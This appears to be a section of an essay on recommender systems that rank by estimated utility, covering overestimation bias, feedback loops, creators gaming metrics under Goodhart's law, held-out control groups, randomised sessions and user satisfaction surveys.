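### When the ranking changes the data

When a platform starts ranking by estimated utility, it changes the data it will use for its next estimate. It also ranks some items at the top because it has overestimated their utility. In the earlier simulation settings, the cluster with the highest estimated utility after 1,000 sessions is the best of the ten only 34% of the time. If the best cluster has a utility of 1 and the others have none, the chosen cluster has an average estimated utility of about 1.7 but an average true utility of 0.34. After 12,000 sessions, both averages are close to 1.

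Refitting on new visits can correct such errors, but only for content that the user still sees. If every session comes from the chosen cluster, the platform can't learn that another cluster would have been better. The item embeddings may also shift, because platforms compute them partly from engagement, and a new ranking changes who engages with each item. The user vectors and the embeddings must therefore come from compatible versions.

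Creators will adapt as well. The Knight-Georgetown Institute notes in *Better Feeds* that creators ask followers to like a post or send a message because they believe the algorithm rewards it, and that retailers offer contest entries in exchange for reviews or shares. If items ranked higher for producing lasting return, creators could split a tutorial into daily parts or end each video on a cliffhanger. They could also imitate valued content. Because the model scores an item by its embedding, a video that resembles a good language lesson but teaches nothing would also score well until the embeddings distinguished the two.

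A measure can therefore become less reliable once people optimise for it (Goodhart's law), even if no creator changes anything. In an invented catalogue of 1,000 items, utility follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and 990 items have a slow score equal to their utility. The other ten are games with daily streaks, whose habit-forming effect adds 4 to their scores. Across the catalogue, the slow score and utility have a correlation of about 0.93, an excellent result for a validation study. But eight or nine of the ten highest-scoring items are games, and the average utility of that top ten is about 0.7, compared with 2.7 for the ten most useful items. A random sample of sessions from before the launch would contain very few of these games, so the platform has to repeat the validation on the content that the new ranking promotes.

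### Keeping a check on the objective

The platform should keep some users on the previous ranking, as in the 12-month experiments that *Better Feeds* proposes. A new held-out group would start each year. The platform would freeze the design of the group's ranking but keep retraining its models, since stale models would make the old ranking look worse than it was. The independent auditors would check that the platform did this.

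The Knight-Georgetown Institute's proposed measures include retention after 1, 6 and 12 months, user surveys, and indicators of harm. The surveys matter most for a ranking based on return visits. The utility item and the impulse item in the example both produce 1.2 visits per unit of time, so comparing retention would not distinguish a ranking that serves users from one that exploits them.

A small share of sessions in every group should also stay random, so that the model is refitted on varied content. If 10 million users each visit twice a week, randomising 1% of sessions gives 200,000 random sessions a week. That is far too few to estimate each user's vector separately, but it is useful for groups of similar users.

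A large platform can survey its users continuously. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kuaishou shows a one-tap satisfaction question with about 0.5% of video views, and that users answer fewer than 2% of those questions. That is less than one answer per 10,000 views, but a platform with a billion views a day could still collect tens of thousands of answers daily. Kuaishou asks during the video, so the answers measure immediate satisfaction rather than what users would say on reflection.

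Smaller services will find it harder. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes a news research platform whose weekly surveys drew very few responses, even though they were short. The platform's researchers are considering paying people to answer. They also found little or no published research on how long a change to a recommender takes to have its full effect, so we can't be confident that 12 months is enough.

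Kuaishou feeds survey answers directly into its ranking model, and optimizing for those answers can distort them, as with any other target. A platform that does this needs a separate question that no model trains on and no team's bonus depends on, such as whether yesterday's session was worth the time. It should also decide before the launch which results would lead it to withdraw the new ranking. A sensible rule is to withdraw it if slow scores rise but answers to the separate question fall relative to the held-out group, even if more people are coming back.
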